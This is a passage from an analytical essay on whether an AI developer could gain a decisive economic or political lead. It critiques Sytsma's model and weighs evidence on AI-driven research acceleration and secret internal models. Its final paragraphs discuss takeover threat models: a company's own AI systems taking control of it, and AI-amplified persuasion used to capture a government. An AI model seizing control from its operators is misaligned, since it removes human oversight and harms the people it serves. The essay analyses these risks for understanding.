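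The formula also fits the model badly. Under the formula, a fourfold speed-up would add about 0.53 to the gap each year, whatever its size, but in the model λx multiplies the gap, so the yearly addition keeps getting larger. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead and adds 0.53 a year has technology about 220 times as good as its rival's after ten years. If the gap instead grows exponentially at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, the leader's technology becomes more than a million times as good in the same time. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

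The model is also about blocs, and AI developers differ from blocs in that they buy chips from the same suppliers, hire one another's staff and sell to the same customers. The United States could have a decisive economic advantage over China while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to compete with one another.

Knowledge probably spreads much faster between companies too. At Sytsma's lowest value for λx, −0.30, a gap halves in a little over two years. Leads among AI developers have often disappeared within a year. If they halved every six months, λx would be about −1.4. With λz at −0.2, a lead would then widen only if the feedback βρ exceeded 0.28. Even with β and ρ both at 0.5, βρ would be only 0.25. But past leads shrank when developers published more of their research and sold their best models, and those conditions may not last.

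### Evidence that research is speeding up

AI clearly helps AI researchers, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic reports that its staff add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but that does not mean they do eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa uses this figure in *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from METR, which tests AI models. He thinks that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Progress might still not be twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

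Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, provides a different kind of evidence. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

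This looks like the result of a self-reinforcing process, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then apparently fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the faster pace will not last unless something else sustains it.

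OpenAI's figures fit this account quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on this measure than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the graph partly reflects how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small.

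Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. The slow fall in loss before 2026 therefore understates progress in that period, and the later fall does not mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast.

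Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four broader measures it examined. It attributes the change to reasoning models, an improvement in training that developers could have made without AI doing the research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

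The most direct investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but, before publication, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore read METR's general conclusions but cannot check most of the reasons for them. METR adds that much of this evidence was ambiguous, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

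*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models. The points fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The graph has few points, though, and other lines would fit them too. A 1.6-fold speed-up would be far below the threefold to sixfold speed-up that Eth and Davidson consider, and further still below the 25-fold speed-up in *AI 2027*.

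### Whether rivals speed up too

To gain a decisive lead, the leading developer needs a speed-up that its rivals lack. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still being updated) compares OpenAI and Anthropic on an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it stayed ahead for a while. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it became about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up.

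Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI. If AI agents had sped up research on top of the gain from reasoning, we might expect one of the companies to have accelerated twice, but each accelerated only once. The data are too sparse to rule out a smaller effect from agents.

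According to nostalgebraist, an improvement in research methods gave OpenAI a lead of a year or more, and then its rival made the same improvement. Boeing similarly had the best airliner for a year before Douglas caught up. This pattern would be a poor guide to the future if the next improvement helped a developer find another before its rivals had matched the first, but there is no public evidence that this has happened yet.

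In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, set the company's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Both curves fall over time, so it is unlikely that only one of the companies is still improving its pretraining. But the curves cannot show which is ahead because, as Mowshowitz explains, companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. The curves also leave out reinforcement learning, so a company could be behind in pretraining and ahead overall.

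The strongest evidence of secret progress comes from Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control over it. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the sources as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more capable than any they have released. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, sell only narrower products based on them, or stop training stronger ones.

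If the companies keep their best models to themselves, they will come closer to the conditions Kokotajlo's original argument requires. Competitors cannot distil a model they have no access to, or use it to speed up their own research. The companies' lead over open-weight models and smaller developers could then grow without appearing in any public ranking. But the report describes two rival companies in this position, and neither would gain a decisive lead this way unless its internal models were much more useful for research than the other's.

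Keeping the best model internal is also expensive, since Anthropic and OpenAI need customers and investors to pay for their computing. A company that stopped selling its best model could lose customers to a competitor selling a slightly worse one. This is Christiano's objection, and it has become stronger as research has become more expensive. It would apply less to Google or to a project with government funding.

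The companies treat secrecy inconsistently. Anthropic told METR that the information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it knows ways to speed up research that it expects would help rivals. OpenAI published its loss figures even though they help competitors see where it stands. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that common safety measures were worth giving competitors that information, and proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining progress. If the leader stopped at such a limit while others were still approaching it, its lead would shrink.

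### Economic leads and power over others

Even a 100-fold lead in income would not automatically give the leader power over everyone else. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply that the leader can force others to obey, and leaves open whether it would lead to political or military dominance.

The economic gap would matter. Suppose the leader's income is 100 times the follower's, and it invests 10 percent of that income in AI hardware each year, the top of Sytsma's range. One year of that investment would equal everything the follower produces in ten years. If the leader spent the same amount on weapons, it would outbuild the follower just as easily.

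But a much richer country cannot always force a poorer one to obey. The American economy is already hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Those weapons make an attack too dangerous, even though North Korea would lose the war. To gain uncontested power over nuclear-armed countries, an AI leader would need a way to disable their weapons or defend itself against them. Superintelligent research might eventually provide one, but Sytsma's equations do not model that possibility.

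The follower could also act before the gap became so large. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich, then tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only about 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier worked better. A follower would need unusual influence over the leader's suppliers to carry out such a policy, although China might try to gain it by threatening Taiwan's chip factories. The model leaves out alliances, so it doesn't cover several followers acting together.

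Companies are much further from this kind of power, because they operate under governments that can tax them, take over their data centres or arrest their managers. In the exchange over the 2019 argument, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of the American government from inside rather than fight it, through lobbying and political campaigns that AI made far more effective. Small groups have taken control of large states many times in history.

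This route would require AI much better at persuasion or politics than anything the company's opponents had, and a government that failed to notice or resist in time. It would not require a monopoly or a 100-fold income gap. Competing developers could expose the attempt or offer similar tools to the other side, so a close rival would make it harder even if that rival earned much less.

Kokotajlo usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of it. Sytsma's model excludes this possibility by assuming that AI reliably does what its operators want. If that assumption is wrong, a company could win the research race and still not gain power itself.
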